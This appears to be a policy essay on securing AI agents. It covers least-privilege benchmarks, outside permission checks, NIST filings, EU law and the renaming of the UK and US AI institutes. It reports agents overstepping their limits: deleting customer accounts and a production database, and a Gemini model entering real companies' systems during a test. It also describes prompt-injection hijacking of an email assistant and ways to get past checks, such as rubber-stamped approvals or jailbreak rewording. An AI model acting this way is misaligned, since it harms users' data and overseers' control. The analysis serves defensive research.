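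Li and Zhao later summarised these results as failure on 47% to 77% of tasks, against 3% for the base model, but they left out Meta SecAlign. This newer method failed at the first step only 5.2% of the time and completed almost as many tasks as the undefended Llama-3-8B. On a separate set of attacks that included both jailbreaks and injections, all the defended Llama models refused less often than their undefended versions. This is Li and Zhao's main evidence that safety training can make an agent less safe. All the models in the study are small, so the result may not hold for the ones that companies now use as agents.

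The third study, *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested ten much stronger models and added no defence training. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and the Chinese models Qwen 3.6-Max, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The requests concerned email, online shops and files.

Each model did two kinds of exercise. In skill selection, it read a request and chose one of 20 "skills", written guides to a type of task. The right answer was the least powerful skill that could do the job. In tool selection, it received one skill's full document, which stated the skill's limits in plain language, and chose from more than 50 tools. Claude Opus 4.7 did best at skill selection but was right only 54.8% of the time. In tool selection, it chose exactly the right set of tools 26.1% of the time.

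The claim that least-privilege behaviour holds for under 15% of requests comes from multiplying these two rates (0.548 × 0.261 ≈ 0.143). GPT-5.4 had the lowest product, at 6.4%. No model handled the same request in both exercises, and Li and colleagues present the product as an estimate. It is also a harsh estimate, because models lost the point for choosing too few tools as well as too many. Multiplying the shares of answers that the benchmark doesn't count as failures gives roughly 16% to 34%. Even those figures may be too low, because in tool selection any tool outside the reference set counted as excess privilege, however weak it was.

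The pattern in the failures is more convincing than the total. Opus 4.7 failed at skill selection on 3.3% of requests that made the necessary authority clear, but on 77.3% of those whose wording hinted at a wider scope. In tool selection, broad tools often needed less input than narrow ones. For example, a tool that tidies a whole mailbox may need no details, while one that moves a single message needs the message and the folder. When the broad tool was more convenient because it needed less input, the models failed on 75% to 98% of requests, with no attacker involved.

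Missing information about authority can't fully explain the tool-selection failures. FORTIS doesn't show the model its privilege levels, but in the tool-selection exercise it does provide the skill's written limits. Li and colleagues conclude that models treat those limits as advice, so something outside the model has to enforce them. But better training might also teach models to follow written limits more reliably.

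### An outside check on the office assistant

A company can put a checking program between the model and the software that carries out its tool calls.

Suppose the company has recorded that, for today's task, the office assistant may read the Suppliers folder, email colleagues and existing customers, and mark customer records as duplicates. That record is the grant, A. When the assistant proposes a tool call, the program uses the tool's name and settings to work out what the call would reach, auth(a), and compares that with A.

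If the assistant asks to read the Suppliers folder, the whole call is within the grant, so the program lets it run. If it asks to read every file in the account, only part of the call is within the grant, and the program can narrow the call to the overlap, auth(a) ∩ A, so that the assistant gets only the Suppliers folder. If it asks to email the customer list to an unfamiliar address, the program holds the call and shows an employee the address and the attachment. The assistant then receives either the result or a message explaining what the program changed or stopped, and continues.

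Li and Zhao also want the program to check the source of the instruction. The program may not be able to identify which sentence led to a call, but it can record that the assistant has read outside mail and require approval for more kinds of action from then on.

Such a program still misses harmful actions that fall within the grant. A hidden instruction could lead the assistant to send the customer list to an existing customer, and the program would allow it because the recipient is permitted. Narrowing a call can also mislead people. An employee who wanted the total value of all the company's contracts might get the total for one folder without realising it. Approval helps only if the employee reads the request, and someone who gets fifty a day will probably start approving them without reading.

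### Which rules can software enforce?

In the Carnegie Mellon University study *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (April 2026), Hong, She and colleagues measured how many of an agent's rules a program like this can enforce. They call such checks symbolic guardrails, meaning that ordinary code makes the decision rather than a second model. They examined 126 rules for three simulated agents: an airline's customer-service agent, a voice assistant in a car, and an assistant for medical records. They judged that code could enforce 93 of the rules, or 74%.

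Most of the checks are simple. For instance, code can confirm that a ticket belongs to the customer who is asking before the airline agent cancels it. Only five of the 93 rules, all medical, needed anything more complex, such as tracking the order of events or where information has gone.

The other 33 rules fell into four groups. Some concerned manner, such as keeping a neutral tone. Some told the agent not to make things up. Others set the order of a conversation, such as asking for the customer's details before the details of the trip. The last group required common sense. The airline agent, for example, must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and someone has to decide what counts as asking. Code could require the exact word "compensation", but a customer who wrote "I want my money back" would not be offered any.

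Hong and colleagues then ran the agents with and without the checks. In both cases the agents had the rules in their instructions.

| Agent | Rules that code can enforce | Model | Tasks with a violation, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 42 of 51 | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | 42 of 51 | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
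| Car | 17 of 18 | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The table counts violations of rules that the researchers had put into code. With the checks on, these had to fall to zero because the code rejected every forbidden call. The agents also completed at least as many tasks as before, which is the more informative result. Hong and colleagues think the error messages helped, since an agent that learns why a call failed can try something else. The airline results came from only 50 tasks, and neither airline improvement was statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that the checks did not make the agents less useful.

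The design of the tools also mattered. In an earlier version of the medical test, the agent had two general commands that could send any request to the records system. Replacing them with eight specific tools reduced the share of tasks with a violation from 39% to 23% before anyone added a check.

These agents had narrow jobs, though, unlike a general office assistant. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent safety and security, and none of the 55 that tested general-purpose agents stated checkable rules that applied across tasks. The medical rules were also artificial. A language model wrote some of them, and an automated version of STPA, the hazard analysis that starts from unacceptable losses, produced the rest. A real hospital's rules might be easier or harder to put into code.

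### What companies and researchers told NIST

In March 2026, more than 930 organisations and individuals sent NIST comments on securing AI agents, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) summarised over 80 substantive comments for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. They found broad agreement that indirect prompt injection is the leading threat and that a company can't count on the model to refuse. The most common recommendation was to apply least privilege, isolate the agent from other systems and monitor it while it runs.

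The agreement is looser in the filings themselves. Wallsten and Oh Lam include the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, among those calling for at least one layer of fixed enforcement outside the model. The Forum's own filing, *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), makes a milder recommendation, which is to combine fixed controls with "dynamic, reasoning-based defenses". It mentions that developers are working on new training methods as well as guardrails, but it also describes prompt injection as "currently unsolved", a notable admission from a body that the developers support.

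Perplexity, which runs agents for millions of users, proposed a layered defence in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It combines training, input filters, isolated environments for agents, and fixed rules for actions with serious consequences. The company also thinks least privilege needs adapting, because a useful agent often needs broad access and works out its steps as it goes. When several agents work together, one with few permissions may persuade another with more to act for it. A program that checks each agent separately could miss this, and Li and Zhao list the passing of authority between agents as an open problem.

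The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, wants fixed controls to come first. Mallah (2026), in *NIST RFI Response*, argues that tricks that deceive a model may also deceive a model supervising it, whereas a fixed control "cannot be deceived because it does not reason". That is true of the program, but an attacker can still deceive the employee who approves exceptions to it. Mallah also wants permissions to expire unless someone renews them, and wants agents to be unable to pass them on.

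BSA, a software trade group, argued, by contrast, that agents behave too unpredictably for rule-based controls to manage easily. This is only partly persuasive, because a rule against deleting records works whatever led the agent to try, so nobody has to predict its reasoning. BSA's related point about agents that switch between tools is stronger, because a series of tool calls can do harm even if the rules permit each one.

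Many of the companies also want agents to have their own identities. If the office assistant logs in as the employee who uses it, it can do everything the employee can, and its deletion of the customer accounts will be logged as the employee's. Okta, Twilio, Cloudflare and others would give each agent its own credentials, with limited permissions that a company can quickly withdraw. This would make mistakes easier to trace and narrow permissions easier to set, but someone would still have to choose the permissions. Some of these companies sell identity products, and Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that NIST could give a company a lasting advantage by adopting its design, even if the standard is voluntary.

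Few of the recommendations in these organisations' filings come with a comparison of trained and enforced limits, so the organisations' agreement is weaker evidence than its breadth suggests.

### The case for training

Fixed rules work best when someone can write them in advance. Suppose an employee tells the office assistant to get everything ready for Thursday's client meeting. The employee would probably be happy for it to read the client's contracts and book a room, but not to open personnel files or send the client a draft price. Nobody has written these limits down, and doing so might take longer than preparing for the meeting. If the company grants broad access so that the assistant has whatever it might need, the checking program will stop very little, but if access is narrow, the program will keep interrupting the work.

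A model is the obvious candidate to infer what the employee would allow. The company could have the model draft a grant from the employee's request before it opens any email, and have the program enforce that draft. Hidden text in an email would then arrive too late to widen the grant. But the draft would only be as good as the model's judgement, which comes from training. Li and Zhao leave open how much authority a system can infer and how much a person must declare, so for tasks like this one their proposal may depend on the kind of learning they distrust.

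Li and Zhao are also too quick to dismiss Meta SecAlign, which puts untrusted text in a separate, labelled channel, on the grounds that someone would need to identify the malicious content beforehand. The software that fetches an email can label it as an email without detecting whether it contains an attack. That label gives the model some of the information about provenance that they say is missing. The model still can't rely on the label alone to decide whether to follow an instruction, since the employee may want the assistant to act on a client's emailed request to move a meeting.

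Models have also become better at following rules, though not steadily. In the airline test, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of tasks with a violation from 52% to 20%, although the researchers couldn't classify another 10% of GPT-5's runs. But in FORTIS, GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in all eight settings. More capable models are evidently not always more restrained, so developers may have to train for restraint directly. Yang and colleagues did this with one small model and more than halved its use of needlessly powerful tools.

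Training can reduce the number of bad calls a model attempts, which an outside check seems unable to do. Cartagena and Teixeira's blocking software reduced leaks without reducing attempts. Fewer attempts would mean fewer interruptions for employees and fewer chances for a badly written rule to let a bad call through.

The value of this training depends on how much harm a mistake can do. Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 tool calls a day and training keeps 99.9% of them within bounds. The company can expect one breach a day, which may be tolerable if the assistant can only mark duplicates but not if it can erase accounts. At 99.999%, it could expect one breach every hundred days. Princeton researchers told NIST that critical infrastructure needs reliability between those two figures, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam. These averages are even less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying.

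### Experiments that could settle it

Researchers could directly test Li and Zhao's claim that training can't teach respect for authority by keeping the request and the tools the same and changing only the model's permissions. For example, a model could be asked to summarise some contracts twice, once with permission to read only the Suppliers folder and once with permission to read the whole account. If it has learned to respect authority, its choice of tools should change with its permissions, even for tools that weren't in its training, whereas a model that has only learned to avoid tools with alarming descriptions will make the same choice both times. The models that Yang and colleagues trained would be good candidates.

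Few companies will have to choose between training and enforcement, so they need a different comparison. Researchers could run current models with restraint training alone, with an outside check alone, with both, and with neither. The tests should include open-ended tasks and let attackers adapt to each defence. Researchers should count completed tasks, actions that exceed the agent's permissions, and requests for human approval. Without the last count, a check that referred every action to an employee would look perfect.

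If training alone produced as few serious breaches as the outside check, even with unfamiliar tools, Li and Zhao would be wrong about the need for enforcement. If the check alone did as well as the combination on every measure, developers could stop training models for restraint. On present evidence, the combination is more likely to do best, with the check preventing the worst actions and training reducing the interruptions.

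Open-ended tasks would be the hardest to score, because they come with no written statement of what the agent may do. Researchers could ask several employees beforehand what they would allow an assistant to do to prepare for the client meeting. If the employees disagreed widely, there would be no clear limit for a trained model to follow or a checking program to enforce.

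## Do agents need legal rules of their own?

A company can limit what its agents may do even if no law requires it. Lawmakers have to decide whether to make such limits compulsory, and whether that would require new rules for agents. The European Union is a useful case because it has a general law on AI, the AI Act, as well as laws on online platforms, software security and personal data.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, thinks its existing rules cover agents, and explains why in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help desk for businesses. The Act defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments". An office assistant that sends emails and deletes records meets this definition. It also usually runs on a general-purpose AI model, for which the Act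 has a second set of rules. Agents are therefore "not a separate category of AI", and both sets of rules apply to them.

Up to three companies share the resulting duties. The developer is responsible for the model, the provider that sells the assistant is responsible for the whole system, and the deployer, the company that uses the assistant, has some duties of its own.

Officials have defended this position with varying confidence. In April 2026, EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the Act covers agents, while the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises advanced AI, was still assessing their risks, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*. The help desk's answer still calls the Commission's thinking "only preliminary". But in July, the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial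 Intelligence* (2026) described the AI Act and the EU's cybersecurity laws as robust to new technology if authorities implement them effectively. In September, a spokesperson told reporters that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, according to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

EU law now mentions agents by name in one place. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the AI Act adopted in July, lists codes for the types of AI system that an independent assessor is qualified to check. One code covers emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI". The code places no duty on anyone who makes or uses an agent, but it suggests that lawmakers expect checking an agent to require particular expertise.

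### Three failures under EU law

Suppose the company with the office assistant is in the EU and bought the assistant from a software vendor. The table shows how the main laws apply to the false letter, the deleted customer accounts and the customer list stolen through a hidden instruction in an email.

| Law | When it applies | False letter | Deleted accounts | Stolen list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
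| Digital Services Act | Now | Only if someone posts it on a platform | No | No |
| AI Act, transparency duties | Since August 2026 | Yes, but only to mark the text as AI-generated | No | No |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Only in high-risk uses | Only in high-risk uses | Only in high-risk uses |
| AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Now, with enforcement since August 2026 | Only if the model could cause such harm on a large scale | Same | Same |
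| Cyber Resilience Act | Mostly from December 2027 | No | Probably not | Yes for installed software, perhaps not for a web service |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Now | Yes, because it makes a false claim about a person | Yes | Yes |

The GDPR is the only law in the table that clearly applies to all three failures. It regulates the use of personal data and predates modern AI agents.

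### Content rules and the Grok case

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online intermediaries and platforms. It doesn't help the director in the false letter, because the letter goes by email from one company to another. The director's best remedy is probably ordinary defamation law.

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act do apply to the assistant. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main ones: chatbots must tell people they are dealing with AI, deepfakes need a label, and AI-generated content must carry a mark that software can detect. Companies that ignore these duties risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). But a mark on the letter would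 show only that AI wrote it, not that the accusation is false.

Agents make it less clear whom a provider has to inform. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chatbot usually affects only the person using it, while an agent may email a stranger or change someone else's account. The Commission has addressed part of this problem in its guidance on Article 50, which names agents as an example of systems that must identify themselves, according to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*. The final version includes wording specifically about agents, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary, *What the EU’s final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*. So regulators can address agents without a new law, at least where an existing duty already nearly covers them.

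The EU did write a new rule about sexual images of real people. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could get its Grok chatbot to undress people in photographs, including children, by typing a short request. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), users generated and spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images on X.

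In January 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation into X under the DSA's rules for very large platforms. Those rules require platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create. A small website offering the same image tool would not have had that duty.

The European Parliament and Council closed this gap with a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system intended for this purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making such images.

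The preamble's examples of safeguards include refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and abuse detection, which are mostly the usual tools of content safety. But the safeguards must also withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them that need no significant technical modification. If a user can defeat a refusal by calling the picture a medical illustration, the provider may be breaking the law. A single duty therefore covers both harmful content and jailbreaks, as people who favour joint management would want.

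The rule also treats harm from content much as Li and Zhao treat harm from actions, because an image's legality can depend on consent that the image doesn't show. Providers of systems intended to make intimate images therefore need a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or needs to enforce the rules it has. The Grok case gives some support to both answers. Existing law let the Commission start investigating about ten months before the ban applied, but only because the tool was part of a very large platform. Having two laws also complicates enforcement. For AI built into such platforms, regulators start with the DSA's risk assessments. The preamble to the amendments allows them to use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The Commission may therefore find it hard to use what it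 learns about Grok under the DSA to enforce the new ban.

### Rules about actions

The AI Act's existing bans do little about an agent's mistakes. The help desk identifies two as particularly relevant to agents, the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. These could apply to a sales agent that pressures confused customers into contracts, but the office assistant did not manipulate anyone when it deleted the accounts.

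The high-risk rules would be more useful. They require a provider to manage risks throughout a system's life, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Nannini and colleagues argue that if an agent can take irreversible actions, reviewing them afterwards may not be enough. The provider might then need a confirmation step before important actions or a way to undo them, either of which would have protected the customer accounts.

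But whether these rules apply depends on what a system is used for. Nannini and colleagues sort common agents into nine categories and work out the legal consequences for each. Most of these categories use the same basic design, a language model that calls tools.

| Type of agent | High-risk under the AI Act? | Other rules that may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Only if it feeds into credit or insurance decisions | DSA, if it works on a platform |
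| Recruitment | Yes | GDPR limits on automated decisions |
| Coding | Not normally | Cyber Resilience Act, if its code goes into products |
| Finance and accounting | Only if it assesses creditworthiness | Investment law, if it gives investment advice |
| Sales and marketing | Not normally | DSA, if it publishes on platforms |
| Research | Only if it feeds into high-risk decisions | Copyright |
| IT operations | Only in critical infrastructure | Cybersecurity rules for essential services |
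| Healthcare | Yes, as a medical device | Medical device law |
| Personal assistant | Not normally | Confidentiality of communications |

The office assistant is closest to a personal assistant that also does some customer service, so it isn't normally high-risk. A coding agent like the one that deleted the PocketOS database isn't normally high-risk either.

A deployer can change this by using the assistant for a new purpose. If the company uses it to rank job applicants, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties. Under the amended Act, the original vendor must then help by sharing documentation and known limitations. The vendor can avoid this obligation by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, and many vendors will probably do so.

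Even high-risk agents still have time to comply. The European Parliament and Council postponed the rules, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems that reach the market before those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

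The duties on the most capable models are already enforceable. They apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations and to others that the Commission designates. A model's autonomy and use of tools can decide whether it is designated. Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If a developer doesn't, the Commission can demand access to the model, require changes, fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or have the model withdrawn.

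These duties concern systemic risks, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely through the products built on a model. A few hundred lost accounts at one company are too few to qualify. The risk might qualify if a widely used model made the same mistake in thousands of companies, but no company could tell from its own records that the mistake was so widespread.

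It is also unclear how far the Commission's powers reach before a model goes on sale. In September 2026, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The Commission told Soares that a developer's duties run from the start of a model's main training to its retirement. But the powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model concern its availability on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, says experts have not agreed on what the AI Office can do about an unreleased model.

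Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the legal powers are sufficient but that the AI Office needs more political backing, money and expertise. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin worries that after an incident, a developer can shut down one model and switch to another. He wants regulators to specify which measures they could require, such as cutting a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem.

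This uncertainty isn't a strong argument for a separate agent category. It comes from the Act's origins in product law, which is built around placing goods on the market. New rules for agents would create the same uncertainty if they also took effect at the point of sale.

### Rules about security

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure against attack. It would cover both an assistant that confuses two customers named Maria Santos and one that follows instructions in a stranger's email. The Act puts agent safety and system security in one article, though a company could still give the work to separate teams.

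Nannini and colleagues argue that this article requires an agent's provider to enforce least privilege outside the model, so that an agent that summarises email can read messages but not send or delete them. Li and Zhao's proposal is similar, but Nannini and colleagues derive theirs from a legal duty. The Act doesn't prescribe a particular design, though, so a provider could try to show that it had achieved enough security in another way.

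Developers of the largest models have a separate duty to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. That duty mainly helps prevent people from stealing the model or tampering with it. It doesn't prevent an email from hijacking an assistant built on the model, because that attack requires neither.

For these developers, the EU has largely chosen joint management. Those who follow its voluntary code of practice each write a single "Safety and Security Framework". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses how the code allocates responsibility. A developer has to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the work is sound. It must also give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power. These requirements are a reasonable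 answer to the worry that a joint team leaves nobody in charge of a particular task, but they apply to the developer, not to the company that gives an assistant its credentials.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers many more products, including ordinary software. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and from 11 December 2027 they will have to design their products securely. A product doesn't have to be high-risk to be covered, so the law could apply to the office assistant. But Nannini and colleagues note that an agent available only as a web service may fall outside the law. The vendor's duties could then depend on whether employees install the assistant or open it in a browser, although the hidden instruction in the email works the same way in both cases.

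The overlap between the two laws may create another problem. The amended AI Act treats a high-risk system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act. Nannini and colleagues warn that the general standards for the Cyber Resilience Act cover conventional weaknesses, such as poor encryption and insecure default settings, but not prompt injection. If meeting those standards were enough, an agent could pass while remaining easy to hijack. The amendments' preamble partly addresses this concern, because it counts compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act only to the extent that the manufacturer's formal declaration covers Article 15's requirements. How well this limit works will depend on what regulators accept in those declarations.

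The GDPR already requires companies to protect personal data against both accidental loss and unlawful access. One duty therefore covers the deletion and the theft, and nobody has to first establish whether there was an attacker.

In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority published 71 pages of guidance on how the GDPR applies to agents. It adopted a "rule of 2", which Nannini and colleagues trace to Willison's "lethal trifecta" through a security framework from Meta. Under the rule, an agent without human oversight should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, have access to sensitive data, and take autonomous actions that affect people. The office assistant does all three, so a company that followed the guidance would have to remove one of them or have a person supervise the assistant.

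This guidance is the best evidence for the Commission's view that general laws are adequate for agents, because a regulator used the GDPR, a law from 2016, to apply a practical rule from security research. But it is advice from one national authority and covers only personal data. The GDPR would probably not apply if the assistant deleted a folder of engineering drawings.

### The gap between the laws

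Nannini and colleagues also find a legal gap that guidance can't easily close. Suppose a family uses an agent to tidy a shared calendar, and the agent deletes a daily reminder to give a grandparent heart medicine. A general calendar agent isn't a medical device, so the AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply. Nobody attacked the agent, so the Cyber Resilience Act would help little. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation requires consumer products to be safe, but it probably doesn't cover software that isn't part of a physical product.

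As a result, no law requires the vendor to check in advance that the agent won't hurt people in normal use. The vendor might have to tell the family that they are dealing with AI and to protect the calendar from hackers, yet have no specific legal duty to prevent the dangerous deletion. The rules for content and security leave this gap in agent safety.

The grandparent could still seek compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and AI and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes, so the company with the deleted customer accounts would have to rely on its contract with the vendor. Liability also gives a vendor less guidance than a rule would about which precautions to take.

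A second gap concerns the services that agents call. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with its suppliers, but an agent may choose a tool that its provider has never heard of. If the PocketOS deletion had happened under EU law, the AI Office would have supervised Anthropic's model and a national authority would probably have supervised Cursor's agent. Railway only ran the interface that carried out the deletion, so it would have been neither a model provider nor a system provider under the Act. Yet Railway made the most useful fix, a 48-hour delay on deletions.

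A third difficulty is testing agents in advance, because they can use their tools in so many different sequences. Nannini and colleagues calculate that an agent with k tools can take up to kⁿ different paths through a task of n steps, which is 3.2 million for 20 tools and five steps. An agent may also change after the test as it accumulates memories or finds new combinations of tools. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a concept that suits a software update better than gradual change.

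They conclude from this that providers can't lawfully sell a high-risk agent in the EU if its behaviour may drift in ways they can't trace. In April 2026 they called this the current legal position, but the EU then postponed the high-risk rules, so it is better read as a warning about December 2027. The warning is more convincing for agents that keep learning from use than for those that only choose from a fixed set of tools. Nannini and colleagues themselves accept such choices as ordinary behaviour if the provider has tested and documented them.

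The first two gaps are better reasons for new law than the third. A legal category for agents could fill the first gap by creating a duty where none exists, and the second by covering the companies whose tools agents use. It would do little about the third, because any law that relies on tests before sale needs a way to tell whether the agent still behaves as it did in the test.

### Singapore and China

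Singapore has separate documents on governing AI agents and on securing them. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agentic AI, which Nannini and colleagues describe as the first national framework of its kind. Under the framework, organisations should limit an agent's risks before using it and keep people meaningfully accountable. The Cyber Security Agency had already released draft guidance on securing agents in October 2025 for consultation, as an addition to its general guidelines on securing AI systems.

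Under this division, the first document mainly covers the deleted accounts and the second mainly covers the hijacked email assistant, but a company that followed either might well limit the assistant's credentials. This overlap does little harm because both documents are voluntary, so a company can adopt the stricter advice. If both were binding and two regulators enforced them, the company could face two investigations into one credential that allowed too much access.

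China began by regulating content. Its interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. They hold providers responsible for what their models produce, and prohibit content such as incitement to overthrow the state. Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for safety and security, so "security requirements" in an English translation may refer largely to what a chatbot is allowed to write.

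By June 2026, China's cyberspace administration had issued rules for intelligent agents, according to *The month in 5 bytes* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Hogan Lovells. Officials evidently treated agents as a subject of their own, even though Chinese uses one word for both safety and security.

The two countries' documents show that a government can address agents separately without first settling how safety and security differ, but they are too recent to show whether doing so prevents failures. Singapore's approach is also hard to compare with the EU's because its guidance is voluntary. Singapore could revise it within months if its definition of an agent turned out to be a poor one, whereas the EU would have to amend a law that companies had already spent money to comply with.

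### What an agent category would add, and what it would cost

The main benefit of a separate category is that legal duties could depend on what an agent can do, regardless of the industry it is used in. An agent that can delete records, spend money or contact outsiders might need permission limits outside the model, a delay or approval before irreversible actions, and a log that distinguishes its actions from its user's. Nannini and colleagues already derive similar measures from the high-risk rules. A separate category would extend them to coding agents, office assistants and agents that manage family calendars.

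The first drawback of separate rules is that they would need a definition of an agent. In its answer, the help desk calls the line between agents and other AI "blurry and still evolving", and the body that maintains the international standard for AI terms is revising it. If the definition included every system with a tool, it would cover a chatbot that looks up the weather, but if it included only systems that work alone for hours, it would miss an assistant that deletes 300 accounts in a single step. Companies with products near the boundary would also have a reason to redesign or relabel them to stay outside the definition.

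Enforcement would also cost more, because a new category would add work for both the AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Responsibility for the systems built on those models is already divided. If one company makes both the model and the assistant, the AI Office usually supervises the assistant, but if the vendor licensed the model from someone else, a national authority does. A new category would also need technical standards, and the EU has just delayed other rules because the standards for them were not ready.

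Narrower changes could achieve part of the benefit. Lawmakers could extend the product safety regulation to software, which would cover the family calendar without having to define an agent. This change would not help the office assistant's owner, because that regulation protects consumers. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list only in areas already on it, such as employment and education, so it can't simply add office assistants.

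Another approach is to regulate a harm whether it comes from a chatbot, an app or an agent, as the ban on sexual images does. The test under that ban is whether the harm was foreseeable and whether the provider had reasonable safeguards. Lawmakers could write a similar rule about irreversible actions that a user never authorised. It would be harder to draft, because people mostly agree on what an intimate image is but may disagree about whether "remove the duplicates" authorised a particular deletion. Still, lawmakers could require reasonable safeguards without settling every such case in advance.

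On present evidence, a rule of this kind looks like a better first step than a full legal category for agents. It would address the clearest gap, and the other problems with agents seem to come more from untested powers, late standards and staff shortages than from missing definitions. This judgement could easily change, because regulators have had their main AI Act powers for only four months.

A review of incidents would be the most direct way to find out whether agents need their own rules. Investigators could check whether the companies involved in each serious agent failure had met all their legal duties. The EU would need new rules if most companies had complied, and better enforcement if most had broken existing rules. A deletion like PocketOS's could be hard to classify, because a court might decide that the GDPR already required better protection for a live customer database.

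Researchers will be able to run another test from December 2027, when the high-risk rules start to apply. By then, a vendor may use the same model to build a recruitment agent that is subject to the rules and a scheduling agent that is not. Researchers could give both agents tasks of similar difficulty and compare how often each exceeds its permissions, how much useful work it completes and how much the vendor spent on compliance. They would also need results from before the rules applied, since vendors may already be more careful with recruitment agents. If the regulated agents improved much more than the others at a modest cost, there would be a strong case for extending the same duties to all agents that can do serious damage.

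## Should public AI institutes work on security alone?

The EU gives its regulators power over companies that sell AI, while Britain and the United States have relied more on public institutes that test models with the developers' cooperation. Both governments announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and both removed "safety" from their institute's name in 2025. The institutes can't fine anyone, but a developer that knows which dangers a government will test for has a reason to work on those first.

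### The two renamings

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, published the same day, ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would study serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would also gain a criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

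It's unclear how much the institute's daily work changed. Kyle said in the announcement that the work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start. Both had reasons to play down any disruption, but the announcement doesn't mention any project that would end.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave more detail in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. His own department would deal with bias, partly through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce bias and discrimination. He also wrote that risks might come from "the models themselves", a subject that a strict security remit might have left out, as well as from malicious people who misuse them.

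On 3 June 2025, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which stayed inside NIST. He complained that people had used national security as a guise for "censorship and regulations". The department gave the center six tasks, and bias isn't in any of them.

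| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Dropped** | Any focus on bias or freedom of speech | "Safety" from the name, but no project that the department identified |
| **Kept** | Research on weapons, cyberattacks and risks from the models themselves | Voluntary agreements to test developers' models, and guidelines on securing AI |
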